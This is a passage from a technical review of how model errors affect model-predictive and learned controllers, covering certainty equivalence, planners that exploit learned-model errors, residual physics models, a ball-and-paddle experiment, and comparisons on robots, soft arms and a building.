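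(On a machine that is stable without control, the wrong sign isn't always fatal. With $a=0.8$, the machine survives any estimate below $-4b$, because the misdirected commands are too weak to overcome its own tendency to settle.)

A constant offset, by contrast, moves a drone off its path, perhaps by a lot, but the deviation doesn't keep growing unless the motors reach their limits. Suppose the model also leaves out a steady force that adds $d$ to the state at every step, roughly as the extra lift near the floor does for a hovering drone. If $\lambda$ is the factor per step, the deviation settles at $d/(1-\lambda)$, which is $d$ when $\hat b$ is right and $25d$ when $\hat b=5b$. A linear loop diverges because of an error in how the modeled motion *changes* with the state or the command.

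A similar distinction holds for MPC on nonlinear machines. In *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026) assume that the model is exact at the target and that its error elsewhere is at most a constant times the sum of the sizes of the state and the command. If the constant is small enough, the machine converges to the target exponentially. They note that if the model is also wrong at the target, one can guarantee only that the machine ends up near it.

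### When the recording doesn't show the danger

Engineers can't always tell from recorded data which kind of error they have. *When are two systems similar?*, a tutorial from the control software project JuliaControl, works through an example from Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*. The first system responds to a command with a gain of 100 and a lag of one second. The second is the same but has two further lags of 0.025 seconds each. Their responses to a sudden command look the same when plotted over six seconds, and a little measurement noise would make them very hard to tell apart. With simple feedback around each, the first is stable but the second is unstable.

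A third system in the example is unstable without feedback, so its response to the same command grows without bound while the first system's levels off. Under feedback, the two behave almost identically, with deviations that decay at rates of 99 and 101 per second. Control engineers measure this similarity with the ν-gap, a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is small when two systems behave alike under feedback. The ν-gap is 0.02 between the first and third systems, and 0.89 between the first and second, which respond almost identically without feedback.

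The missing lags are realistic. Simple quadrotor models omit similar motor dynamics, and 0.025 seconds is barely longer than the time between samples in the drone recordings described earlier. The failure also depends on the controller. According to JuliaControl, cutting the feedback gain to a fifth of its value makes the second system stable too. A lower gain lets the controller tolerate more model error but slows its response.

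### The cost of a small error

The controllers above treat the fitted model as if it were the truth, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, worked out the price of doing so for linear systems with any number of states. The true system is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise, and the cost is the long-run average of $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$, which penalises deviations and commands. If the estimates of $A$ and $B$ are each off by at most $\varepsilon$, the cost $\hat J$ of the resulting controller and the best possible cost $J_\star$ satisfy

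$$\hat J-J_\star\le C\varepsilon^2 .$$

The result assumes that the objective penalizes every deviation and every command ($Q$ and $R$ are positive definite), that the commands can steer the system from any state to any other, and that $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The constant $C$ is larger for systems that are hard to steer or that stay close to instability even under the best controller.

The square appears because the cost varies smoothly and is lowest at the best controller, so a small change in the controller hardly changes the cost. In the one-number example, with noise of variance 1 and a cost that counts only $x^2$, the average cost is $1/(1-\lambda^2)$. An estimate of $b$ that is 10% too high raises this by 1.2%, and one that is 20% too high raises it by 4.2%. At $\hat b=5b$ the cost is nearly 13 times the optimum, and at $6b$ it is infinite. The square law holds only near the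 optimum, so the theorem doesn't cover the large errors that make controllers fail.

The theorem is informative about how cost scales with model error but not about how much error a given machine can tolerate, because one factor in the bound is the fifteenth power of a number that depends on the system. For the one-number machine with $b$, $Q$ and $R$ all equal to 1, this factor alone is about 11 million. Mania and colleagues also compare certainty equivalence with a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for a range of possible models. The bound on the robust controller's excess cost grows with $\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon^2$, but it holds for much larger errors. They conclude that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate, as it is likely to be for an engineer with a crude physics model and a few minutes of data.

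### Better predictions, worse control

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used the term "objective mismatch" for training a model to predict accurately when the goal is good control. In their experiments, more accurate one-step predictions did not always go with better control. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, pointed out that an accurate model can lead to poor control if the controller learns to steer toward the few states where the model is wrong, while an inaccurate model can lead to good control if the controller's actions never expose the model's errors.

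Pagadala (2026), in *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain*, traces the mismatch to an error much like the one in $\hat b$. The experiment simulated populations of 64 neurons that fire faster under brighter light. Every 50 milliseconds, the controller tried 101 light levels in a learned model and applied the one with the best predicted result for tracking a target firing rate. The neurons' sensitivity to light varied between populations, and no controller received its value. Training the neural model for up to 10,000 passes through the data instead of 900 cut its one-step prediction error from 1.61–1.85 Hz to about 1.4 Hz. But on 50 new populations, the tracking error at normal sensitivity rose from 1.31 to 1.89 Hz. At 1.4 times normal sensitivity, it rose from 2.6 to 4.5 Hz.

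Pagadala suspected that the network was not adjusting its predicted effect of light to each population. In the one-number example, if a population is more sensitive than the model predicts, $\hat b$ is too low and the controller overreacts. To test this suspicion, Pagadala gave the network one extra input, a running estimate of the population's sensitivity computed from recent prediction errors. On 50 further populations, at normal and higher sensitivities, longer training improved tracking by 1.07 Hz with the extra input but worsened the original network's tracking by 1.09 Hz. In a separate linear model, updating only the sensitivity estimate gave 87% of the benefit of updating all ten coefficients.

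This evidence is unusually direct because Pagadala fixed the predictions before simulating the test populations. However, the effects shrank to about 0.04 Hz or less in much noisier populations, and the experiment measured tracking error rather than failures.

Results on robot and vehicle models are less clear. *Scaling Law of Neural Koopman Operators* (2026) compared several learned models on simulated and real robot control tasks. An unstructured neural network had the lowest prediction error on a humanoid and a four-legged robot, but prediction error alone did not account for the control results. The models also ran under different planners, which makes them harder to compare. In *DynSSM* (2026), a learned model for racing cars gave the paper's MPC the best closed-loop results, although the model did not have the lowest error on every prediction measure.

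Lower prediction error still often means better control. *Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor* (2026) fitted several predictors to linear systems in 10,000 simulated runs. Predictors with more built-in structure were generally more accurate and gave better control, with the largest differences on small data sets. This is consistent with the case for corrected models, which also add structure when data are scarce. The mismatch between prediction error and control performance matters most when a model's average error falls but its prediction of a command's effect does not improve, or gets worse.

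### How a planner finds the model's errors

The controller in the one-number example computes a single command from a formula. An MPC planner instead compares many candidate plans and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, which creates a further problem. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, and the model's errors in scoring them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen plan will look about 2.9 better than it is, because the planner picks the plan whose cost the model underestimates most. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which studies why planners fail with learned visual models, calls this the optimizer's curse, a term from decision theory.

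More searching can make failure more likely. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in planners that use full models learned from images. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. They executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. When the task was to steer through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the 30 rounds.

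On the same task, the model's predicted cost distinguished failing plans from successful ones about as well as chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the share of lost problems on that task from 52% to 37%, but the share stayed at 16% on a cube-moving task. The plans for the cube combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the task. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. Some of the failures in the wall task came from position labels in the training data that didn't match the images. These tests ran each plan to the end without measuring again, whereas MPC would replan along the way. Even with replanning, a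 check that penalised implausible plans raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%.

In another case, described in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model of a robot arm predicted that a grasp that missed the cube would still attach it to the arm. A planner trained on that model could therefore learn to miss. Adding the failed attempts to the training data and retraining both the model and the planner raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4% to 88.6%. With a second model, success rose from 66.6% to 84.8%.

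*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, with a large enough set of possible behaviours, practically every model that isn't equivalent to reality is exploitable, even an accurate one. The wrong sign of $\hat b$ is an extreme example, since it reverses the ranking of pushes to the left and right. Doubling every prediction, however, leaves all rankings unchanged. Even when a model is exploitable, the planner may not encounter a reversed pair, and the loss may be tiny. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen limit.

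Some planners show little sign of exploiting errors in the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found small differences between predicted and actual returns on a two-link swing-up task, probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that all its planners were too optimistic by nearly the same amount. It found no evidence that combining gradient-based and sampling search exploited the model more than sampling alone. Optimism common to all planners may come from how the model was fitted, so a gap between predicted and actual results isn't by itself proof of exploitation.

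### Long predictions and jagged errors

A longer plan gives errors more time to grow. In the one-number machine, suppose the model is off by $\delta$ at every step and the planner feeds its predictions back in. After $k$ steps the predicted state is off by

$$\delta\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{k-1})=\delta\,\frac{a^k-1}{a-1}.$$

With $a=1.2$ and $\delta=0.01$, the error is 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.8 after 30. With $a=0.8$ and the same $\delta$, it never exceeds 0.05. The same one-step error can therefore be acceptable for a machine that settles by itself but too large for one that tips over.

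Training on long predictions helps, but *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) reports a case where it wasn't enough. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the error of one model trained this way grew steadily over a long run. The error stayed bounded only when the researchers also constrained how the model represented the state.

In a closed loop, a new measurement at every step removes the accumulated error, but by then the error has already influenced the choice of the first command. Still, a longer horizon doesn't always require a better model. Moldenhauer and colleagues prove a limit on model error that holds for every horizon above a minimum length. A good plan drives the state towards its target, which counteracts the growth of errors. The proof requires the error to shrink as the machine nears the target, so it doesn't cover a constant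 $\delta$.

Planners that follow gradients can also be misled by a small error if its slope is steep. They change a command in the direction that the model predicts will lower the cost, so they depend on the slope of the predicted cost. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(1000u)$ in the predicted cost of a command $u$ is never larger than 0.01, but its slope varies between $-10$ and 10. If the true cost has a slope of 2, the predicted slope has the wrong sign for about 44% of commands.

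*CriticJEPA* (2026) looked for this problem in a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From 720 saved states, a gradient-based planner refined its plans for up to 90 steps, and the researchers compared the predicted and executed results. The extra steps mainly improved the predicted score. In the cart-pole paper, one learned model succeeded in every trial with a sampling planner but failed in every trial with a gradient-based planner and with a linear controller computed from the model. Both failed methods use the model's slopes, while the sampling planner needs only its values, so wrong slopes are a plausible explanation.

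### Starting from a model that already works

These results suggest a reason other than average accuracy to prefer a corrected model to a full model. Suppose the physics equations for the one-number machine give $\hat b=1.5b$. The controller works, with a factor of 0.4 per step. A learned correction then adds $c$ to the estimate. The ideal correction is $-0.5b$, but the loop remains stable for any $c$ between about $-0.95b$ and $4.5b$. Even a correction of the right size and the wrong sign, $+0.5b$, only slows the recovery to a factor of 0.6. An engineer who can guarantee that $c$ never exceeds $0.9b$ in size knows before seeing any data that the loop will be stable.

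For a machine with many states, the argument rests on the triangle inequality:

$$\big|f-(\hat f+r)\big|\le\big|f-\hat f\big|+|r| .$$

If the physics model's error is below the limit that the control loop tolerates, any correction smaller than the difference leaves the loop stable, even if the correction is inaccurate. An accurate correction may be larger, because the corrected model then has little error. Control theory has several versions of this argument. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, a chapter summary from the website of Åström and Murray's textbook, derives one from the small-gain theorem, by which a stable loop stays stable if the added error is small enough at every frequency. The ν-gap gives another, since a controller with a stability margin of $m$ also stabilises every system within a gap of $m$ from the one it was designed for.

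A full model has no comparable guarantee. It has to represent the whole motion, so any limit on its size must allow $\hat b=b$, and therefore also allows $\hat b=-b$. Whether $\hat b$ falls in the stable range depends entirely on the data and the training. If it does, the full model is as safe as a corrected model with the same errors.

The argument is hard to apply because of how much model error it tolerates. Moldenhauer and colleagues illustrate their theorem on an inverted pendulum whose model differs from the true system only through numerical approximation, by about 1.5 parts in a million, and they acknowledge that their limits may be quite conservative. The unmodelled lift on a drone near the floor is a much larger error. The limit also depends on the model used for planning, so a correction that makes the predicted machine harder to control also reduces the error tolerated. For most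 real machines, then, the evidence that the physics model lies in the stable range is just that a controller using it already works.

A correction without limits can also destabilise the loop. If the physics model's estimate is $1.5b$, a correction of $-b$ brings it to $0.5b$, and the loop is unstable. A correction of $-1.5b$ brings the estimate to zero, where the controller's command would be infinite. A correction of $-1.6b$ brings it to $-0.1b$, which multiplies the deviation by 13.2 at every step. Ordinary training doesn't prevent such corrections away from the recorded states, and a planner makes reaching those states more likely because it favours states where the correction is too optimistic.

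Limiting the size of the correction may not be enough either. The steep sine wave above never exceeds 0.01, but as a correction to the predicted motion it would change the local effect of a command by up to 10. A controller that uses slopes is affected by the correction's Lipschitz constant, which is its maximum slope, and some methods limit this as well as the correction's size. If the physics model starts outside the stable range, a small correction may leave it there, so the correction has to be accurate. If the model starts inside the range, the argument implies fewer controller failures as well as smaller errors, so a test has to count failures, such as dropped balls in a ball-and-paddle task.

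## The ball-and-paddle experiment

Few experiments train a full model and a corrected model on the same data and then count controller failures. *Learning Task Agnostic Sufficiently Accurate Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which a simulated robot has to keep a ball bouncing on a paddle at a chosen location. *Sufficiently Accurate Model Learning for Planning* (Zhang, Paternain and Ribeiro, 2021) reports it again, with more theory and two more test systems. With ordinary training, the controller failed in a fifth of the trials when it used the full model and in none when it used the corrected model. But changing the training objective, without adding any physics, also removed nearly all of the failures with the full model.

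### One bounce at a time

Between bounces the ball flies freely, so the controller can influence it only through the collision. Each command sets the paddle's velocity at impact and its orientation, which the equations represent by the normal $n$, a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the paddle's face. The base model predicts the ball's velocity after the bounce:

$$v^+_{\text{ball}}=\alpha\big(v_{\text{rel}}-2n(n\cdot v_{\text{rel}})\big)+v_{\text{paddle}},\qquad v_{\text{rel}}=v^-_{\text{ball}}-v_{\text{paddle}}.$$

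Subtracting the paddle's velocity gives the ball's motion as seen from the paddle. The term $2n(n\cdot v_{\text{rel}})$ reverses the part of that motion perpendicular to the paddle's face. The coefficient of restitution $\alpha$ is the fraction of this relative speed that the ball keeps after impact, and the last term adds the paddle's velocity back. The formula leaves out spin, air drag and friction between ball and paddle, and it assumes the paddle is too heavy for the ball to slow it.

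The equations of free fall predict where the ball will return to paddle height, given its velocity after the bounce. The controller searches for the paddle velocity and orientation that bring this point closest to the target, while keeping the relative speed at impact between two limits. It follows the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the command and plans only one bounce ahead. Once the ball is in the air, the controller calculates where it will come down, moves the paddle there and aims again.

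### The data and the networks

Zhang and colleagues used a simulator because it let them put a known error into the base model. In the 2019 paper, the paddle's roll angle is off by 0.1 radians, or almost 6 degrees. A robot could easily cause this error by gripping the paddle slightly crooked. They ran the controller with this faulty model for the equivalent of 42 minutes and trained every network on the resulting data.

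A ball that leaves the paddle at 4 metres per second comes back after about 0.8 seconds, so 42 minutes of bouncing is roughly 3,000 bounces. Each network takes the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's velocity and normal as inputs, and has two hidden layers of 128 units. It therefore has more than 18,000 adjustable weights, or about six for every bounce. With so little data for the size of the network, a good base model should be useful.

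The full model and the learned correction used the same architecture and training settings. The controller ran 500 times with each trained model. Every run had a random target in a square 2 metres wide, a minimum impact speed of 3 to 4 metres per second, and a maximum 1 to 2 metres per second higher. A run counted as a failure if the ball fell off the paddle, or if a bounce sent it too far for the robot to recover. For the other runs, Zhang and colleagues averaged the ball's distance from the target over time. This average reflects both how fast the ball reaches the target and how well it stays there.

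### Training with constraints

Ordinary training minimises the average prediction error, and every recorded bounce counts equally. The alternative that Zhang and colleagues call "sufficiently accurate" model learning starts from the observation that a model is only a means to a controller, so it needn't be equally accurate everywhere. The engineer marks out regions of states and actions and sets a limit on the error in each. In general form, training solves

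$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb E\big[\ell(s,\phi)\,\mathbb I_0(s)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[g_k(s,\phi)\,\mathbb I_k(s)\big]\le 0,\quad k=1,\dots,K.$$

Here $s$ is a recorded transition, $\phi$ is the model and $\ell$ is the loss. Each indicator $\mathbb I_k$ equals 1 inside its region and 0 outside, and $g_k$ measures how far the error exceeds its limit.

For the ball, the loss is the relative error, which is the error in the predicted velocity divided by the true speed after the bounce. An error of 0.5 metres per second counts five times as much for a ball leaving at 1 metre per second as for one leaving at 5. The loss excludes bounces slower than 0.1 metres per second, because dividing by a speed near zero would cause numerical problems and because sensor noise would dominate such measurements on a real machine. A constraint limits the error on these bounces to 0.1 instead.

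A primal-dual algorithm does the training. It combines the loss and the constraint into one function,

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\text{loss}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(\text{constrained error}(\theta)-\epsilon\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\epsilon$ is the limit, and $\lambda\ge0$ acts as a price on exceeding it. Each round takes a batch of data and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. It then raises $\lambda$ if the error is above the limit, lowers it if the error is below, and resets it to zero if it has become negative. As long as the network violates the constraint, the price keeps rising, and eventually training gives up some of the loss to satisfy it. With several constraints, each has its own price. An engineer could get much the same result by adding a weighted penalty to the loss, but would have to find the weight by trial and error.

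Zhang and colleagues prove that this approach loses little in principle. Under mild conditions, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual would have the same optimal value if one could search over all functions. If the network can approximate any of those functions to within $\varepsilon$, the optimal value changes by at most $(\|\lambda^\star\|_1+1)L_\ell\,\varepsilon$, where $\lambda^\star$ contains the optimal Lagrange multipliers for a slightly tightened problem and $L_\ell$ bounds how fast the loss and constraints change with the model. The theorem covers only the best possible solution, and training may still stop at a local optimum, as ordinary training may.

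The constraints also hold only on average, and only for data like the training data. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022), by contrast, presents a way to build output bounds into the network, so no input can produce a prediction outside them.

The 2021 paper's two other tests show the intended trade-off more clearly than the ball experiment does. In one, MPC moves an object to a target over a surface whose friction varies with position. The base model has no friction, and the correction is a tiny network with hidden layers of four and two units. Constraining the error near the target reduced it there from 0.083 to 0.048, but raised the average prediction error over all states from 0.110 to 0.136. Control improved despite the higher average error, with the control cost relative to the starting distance falling from 5.66 to 4.57 over 200 trials.

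The other test is a simulated quadrotor landing with a ground effect. Constraining the error near the floor reduced it there by a factor of about eight, and the average landing cost fell from 4.55 to 4.21. With only five runs and a standard deviation of 1.9, that difference could easily be due to chance.

In the ball experiment, the constraint probably did very little. Its limit of 0.1 applies to an average over the whole data set, in which every bounce faster than 0.1 metres per second counts as zero. If one bounce in a hundred is slower than that, the average error on those slow bounces could reach 10 metres per second without violating the constraint. Slow bounces are also probably rare when the paddle meets the ball at 3 metres per second or more. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from the switch to relative error, although the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that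 of the constraint.

### The results

Both papers print the same results:

| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Failed trials | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Full model | Mean error | 0.3136 | 0.2124 |
| Corrected model | Failed trials | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected model | Mean error | 0.164 | 0.156 |

The mean errors are presumably in metres, like the targets.

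With ordinary training, the full model failed 104 times in 500 and the corrected model never did. Chance in the choice of targets can't explain a difference that large. But constrained training alone cut the full model's failures to 4, so an engineer without equations for the bounce could have avoided nearly all of them by changing the loss function.

With constrained training, the full model failed in 4 of 500 trials and the corrected model in 0 of 500. This is not a clear difference. By Fisher's exact test, two equally reliable models would split four failures at least this unevenly about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). The corrected model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% level. If the observed rates had held over 750 trials per model, there would have been 6 failures against 0, with a p-value of about 0.03.

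These calculations also treat each trained network as fixed. The 500 trials vary the target and the speed limits, but they don't measure how much the failure rate would change after retraining the network from a different random start. With six weights per bounce, it might change quite a lot.

The mean errors favour the corrected model more consistently. Its error was 48% lower than the full model's with ordinary training and 27% lower with constrained training. The 48% figure may understate the gap, because the full model's average leaves out the 104 trials it failed, which may well have had harder targets. Constrained training reduced the corrected model's error by only 5%, from 0.164 to 0.156. The table gives no spread for these averages, so it is unclear whether such a small difference is real.

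Zhang and colleagues suggest that relative error helps because of its effect on the model's gradients. With ordinary training, the full model's errors were about the same size at all ball speeds, whereas with constrained training they grew in proportion to the speed. They suspect that the ordinarily trained model's errors change erratically from one command to the next, which would mislead a gradient-based controller. They didn't measure the gradients, so this remains a hypothesis.

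The table also has no row for the base model alone, so it can't show whether the learned correction prevented any failures. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues explained the absence of failures by saying that the base model works well enough to prevent them. In 2021, they wrote that the base model gives a decent guess but isn't good enough for control by itself. Both statements can be true if the base model keeps the ball in play but away from the target, as their plotted trajectories suggest. In that case, the correction made an already reliable controller more accurate, and the failures came from discarding the equations.

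### Why the tilt did so little harm

An error of 6 degrees in the paddle's angle sounds serious, and it does move the ball a long way. Suppose the ball comes down at speed $v$ on a paddle that isn't moving, loses no speed in the bounce and meets no air resistance. If the paddle's true angle differs by $\theta$ from what the controller believes, the ball leaves at an angle of $2\theta$ to the intended direction, because turning a mirror by some angle turns the reflected ray by twice as much. A ball that should have gone straight up then has a horizontal speed of $v\sin2\theta$ and stays in the air for $2v\cos2\theta/g$. It lands off target by

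$$d=\frac{2v^2\sin2\theta\cos2\theta}{g}=\frac{v^2\sin4\theta}{g}.$$

At 4 metres per second, this comes to about 0.6 metres for a tilt error of 0.1 radians and 1.2 metres for 0.2 radians. A ball that keeps only 80% of its speed would land about 0.4 or 0.75 metres off for the same tilt errors. Even these smaller shifts are well above the corrected models' mean error of about 0.16.

The misses don't accumulate, because each landing point depends on the target and the tilt, and hardly at all on where the previous bounce started. If the ball lands 0.6 metres to the right of the target, the paddle moves there and the controller aims the next bounce 0.6 metres to the left, back towards the target. The tilt causes the same error again, so the ball lands about 0.6 metres to the right of the target once more.

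Under the same simplifications, the ball settles at exactly the distance $d$ from the target, where the tilt cancels the controller's aim and the ball goes straight up. If the ball is slightly away from that point, each bounce multiplies the deviation by

$$1-\frac{1}{\cos4\theta},$$

which is $-0.09$ for a tilt error of 0.1 radians and $-0.44$ for 0.2. The minus sign means that the ball overshoots and lands on alternate sides of its resting point, by less each time. This agrees with the jagged path that Zhang and colleagues plotted for the base model, which tended to overshoot when it corrected the ball's position.

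In terms of the one-number machine, the tilt acts mainly as a constant offset $d$ and has only a mild effect on how the ball responds to commands. The factor reaches $-1$ at a tilt error of about 0.26 radians, or 15 degrees, beyond which the simplified loop would no longer settle. So the base model was wrong in a harmless way partly because the error was small enough. (Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of base errors, and the corrected model had the lower mean error.)

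The full model's errors need not follow any such pattern. They can differ in direction from bounce to bounce and change abruptly with the command, and a single bad bounce ends the trial. If a trial lasted 20 bounces, one bad bounce in about 86 would be enough to produce a failure rate of 20.8%, so a model could be accurate on nearly every bounce in a test set and still fail in about a fifth of its trials.

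### Two descriptions of one experiment

The 2019 and 2021 papers report the same eight numbers but describe different set-ups. In the 2019 paper, the data came from running the controller with the faulty base model. In the 2021 paper, they came from simulating random bounces, again for the equivalent of 42 minutes. The error in the base model also differs. The 2019 text gives a roll error of 0.1 radians, although the plotted example uses 0.2, while the 2021 text gives a rotation of 0.2 radians about the $y$-axis and a wrong coefficient of restitution. Two different experiments are unlikely to produce identical numbers, so at least one description probably doesn't match the runs behind the table.

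The likely cause of the full model's failures depends on how the data were collected. If the base model's controller collected them, they cover the bounces this controller tends to produce. A controller using the full model will choose other commands and may soon reach states the data don't cover. To address this, the 2019 paper describes running the controller with the newly trained model, adding the results to the data and training again, but the main comparison uses a single data set. If the data came from random bounces, coverage should be broader, and the failures would more likely come from having too few bounces for such a large network.

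The uncertainty about the base error matters less for the argument that the error is harmless. A wrong coefficient of restitution makes the ball fly too high or too low, and too far or too short, roughly in proportion to the intended distance. If the error is moderate, the ball still moves in the intended direction, and the next bounce can correct for it.

### Rivals and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, in simulation or on a real robot. A practical weakness of the constrained method is that an engineer has to choose the regions and limits by hand. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning For Robot Motion Planning* (2021), explores ways of generating constraints partly from data. *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* has a similar aim but changes the data instead of the loss. Its planner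 scores candidate plans higher if they would provide useful training data while still serving the current task, so that the correction becomes accurate where the task requires it.

The ball-and-paddle study also did not compare learning a correction with an obvious alternative. Its base model is wrong mainly in one or two constants, which an engineer could try to measure directly. *TuneNet* (Allevato, Short and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to estimate the difference between the parameters of two models from a single observation of the target system. Such a method might recover the tilt from very few bounces, whereas a learned correction has to learn from data how the tilt affects every combination of ball and paddle velocities. The correction would still have the advantage for effects that the formula omits, such as spin.

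The closest later experiment on real hardware is a juggling robot. Ploeger, Kshirsagar and Peters (2026), in *Task-Error Residual Learning for Real-Robot Five-Ball Juggling*, used two robot arms and a simple ballistic formula that gives the velocity at which each ball should leave the hand. They correct the throwing command and not a dynamics model, so the experiment doesn't replicate the paddle study. After each throw, the system measures where the ball went, converts the miss into an error in velocity $e_n$, and updates the correction $u_n$ by

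$$u_{n+1}=u_n-\eta_n e_n,$$

where $\eta_n$ sets the size of the step. This works because the robot's errors are repeatable. Drag, imperfect motor tracking and other neglected effects shift every throw by nearly the same amount, and the correction absorbs the shift.

In this task, however, a constant offset causes problems because the arms catch at planned positions and don't adjust to the ball's actual flight. For five balls, the final correction was about 0.23 metres per second, which corresponds to a miss of about 23 centimetres over a one-second flight. The first attempt typically ended in a drop, and the robot first completed a full run of 120 throws after 2.2 attempts on average. The paddle robot can tolerate a larger miss because it moves to where the ball comes down.

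Ploeger and colleagues also tested the effect of a formula that is wrong about the direction in which a change in the throw moves the ball. They rotated the assumed direction by a fixed angle and did four runs of ten attempts at each angle. Rotations of up to 30 degrees didn't slow the learning. At 60 degrees the robot learned to juggle more slowly, and at 90 degrees it failed. A step that is off by less than 90 degrees still has a component that reduces the error, so it helps if it is small enough. At 90 degrees that component is zero, and beyond 90 degrees the correction would push the throw the wrong way, as it would if an estimate $\hat b$ had the wrong sign.

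## Comparisons on robots, vehicles and buildings

Few studies besides the ball-and-paddle experiment count controller failures under both a full model and a corrected model. Researchers who build a corrected model usually compare it only with the base model, and those who also test a full model often measure only prediction error. The closest studies cover a pushing arm, soft robots, an apartment, a car and several legged robots.

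### Pushing objects with a hundred examples

The motion of a pushed object depends on the friction underneath it, which a robot can't see. In *ACTIVEPUSHER*, Zhong, Golestaneh and Chamzas (2025) further simplified a 1992 model of slow pushing. Their version treats every object as a rectangle, including a banana, uses one friction ratio for all of them, and assumes that the contact point never slips. They trained one neural network to correct this base model and a second with the same architecture to predict the motion directly. Each network had more than 9,000 weights and at most 100 pushes to learn from.

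On 1,000 held-out pushes per object, the corrected model was clearly more accurate than the full model when training data were scarce, for both simulated and real objects. The paper's headline figure is that the corrected model matched the full model's final accuracy with 55% of the data, but this reflects both the correction and the selection of training pushes. After every ten pushes, the corrected model's training procedure selected the next ten for how informative they were likely to be, while the full model was trained on random pushes. Zhong and colleagues found that selecting the pushes also helped a full model.

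They then used the models to plan sequences of pushes that would either move a mustard bottle into a 10-centimetre square or move a box past two obstacles until a corner hung over the table's edge, so that a gripper could grasp it. The robot first carried out each plan without checking the results along the way, and more accurate models gave higher success rates. But this test again compared a full model trained on random pushes with a corrected model trained on selected ones, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of the physics.

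When the robot could replan after each push, it succeeded every time with the bottle. It still sometimes failed with the box, because a bad first plan could send the box off the table or into an obstacle, and replanning can't undo that.

### Soft robots

A soft arm bends along its whole length, so accurate equations for its motion are slow to solve. Tanveer, Afridi and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing 3D Continuum-Arm Rollouts via Equilibrium Anchoring and Feature-Lifted Residual Learning*, used a much cruder base model. They simulated 4,520 settings of the arm's three tendons, recorded the arm's resting shape for each, and fitted a map $P$ from tendon settings to resting shapes. At each step, the base model moves the arm halfway to the resting shape given by $P$. It leaves out how the arm swings before coming to rest.

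The correction was learned from 29 simulated movements of six seconds each. The paper also tests a model called "Residual", which is a full model because it learns from the same movements without using the resting shapes. On 19 movements larger and faster than those in training, each model predicted 200 steps ahead with no new measurements. The position error along the arm was 15.3 centimetres for the base model, 12.2 for the full model and 11.3 for the corrected model.

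The corrected model's advantage of 7% over the full model has an unusually clear explanation. By default, the study used linear models, which for a state $x$ and tendon command $u$ are

$$\text{full: } x+W_1x+W_2u,\qquad \text{corrected: } \bar x+W_1\bar x+W_2u,\quad \bar x=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12Pu.$$

Training chooses $W_1$ and $W_2$ separately for each model. Since $P$ is also linear, both forms can represent exactly the same functions of $x$ and $u$. The difference comes from the penalty on large weights, which pulls the corrected model towards the resting shape and the full model towards "nothing moves". (Limits on extreme values during the long predictions may also contribute.)

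The gap was much wider on a real soft tail driven by two air pumps. Tanveer and colleagues trained the models with the pumps switching at 0.25 Hz and tested them at 0.5 and 1 Hz. The corrected model's error was at least 74% lower than the full model's and at least 51% lower than the base model's, although there were only two runs at each frequency. The full model's predictions drifted past the angles the tail can reach.

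Predictions can diverge even with a base model. Tanveer and colleagues compared their method with another kind of corrected model, using a simulated pendulum on a cart. Over four seconds, their method's predictions stayed finite in all ten runs, while the other model's diverged in three. In the remaining seven, the other model was more accurate, with a mean error of 3.4 against 5.1. None of these tests used a controller, and one that measures the state at every step might never encounter this divergence.

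### An apartment with sparse documentation

Sometimes a correction offers almost no advantage over a full model. In *Combining Physics-based and Data-driven Modeling for Building Energy Systems* (2024), von Krannichfeldt, Orehounig and Fink predicted the temperatures of five rooms in a Swiss research apartment. They trained on readings taken every 15 minutes in 2020 and tested on readings from 2021. Their base model was EnergyPlus, a widely used simulator of heat flow in buildings.

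They set up three situations an engineer might face, ordered from least to most information. In the first, the engineer has only weather data and a generic simulation built from facts such as the building's footprint, height, age and type. In the second, the engineer also has detailed construction documents and measurements of the building's total heating and cooling. In the third, each room also has sensors for occupancy, windows and blinds, and the engineer has calibrated the simulator against their readings.

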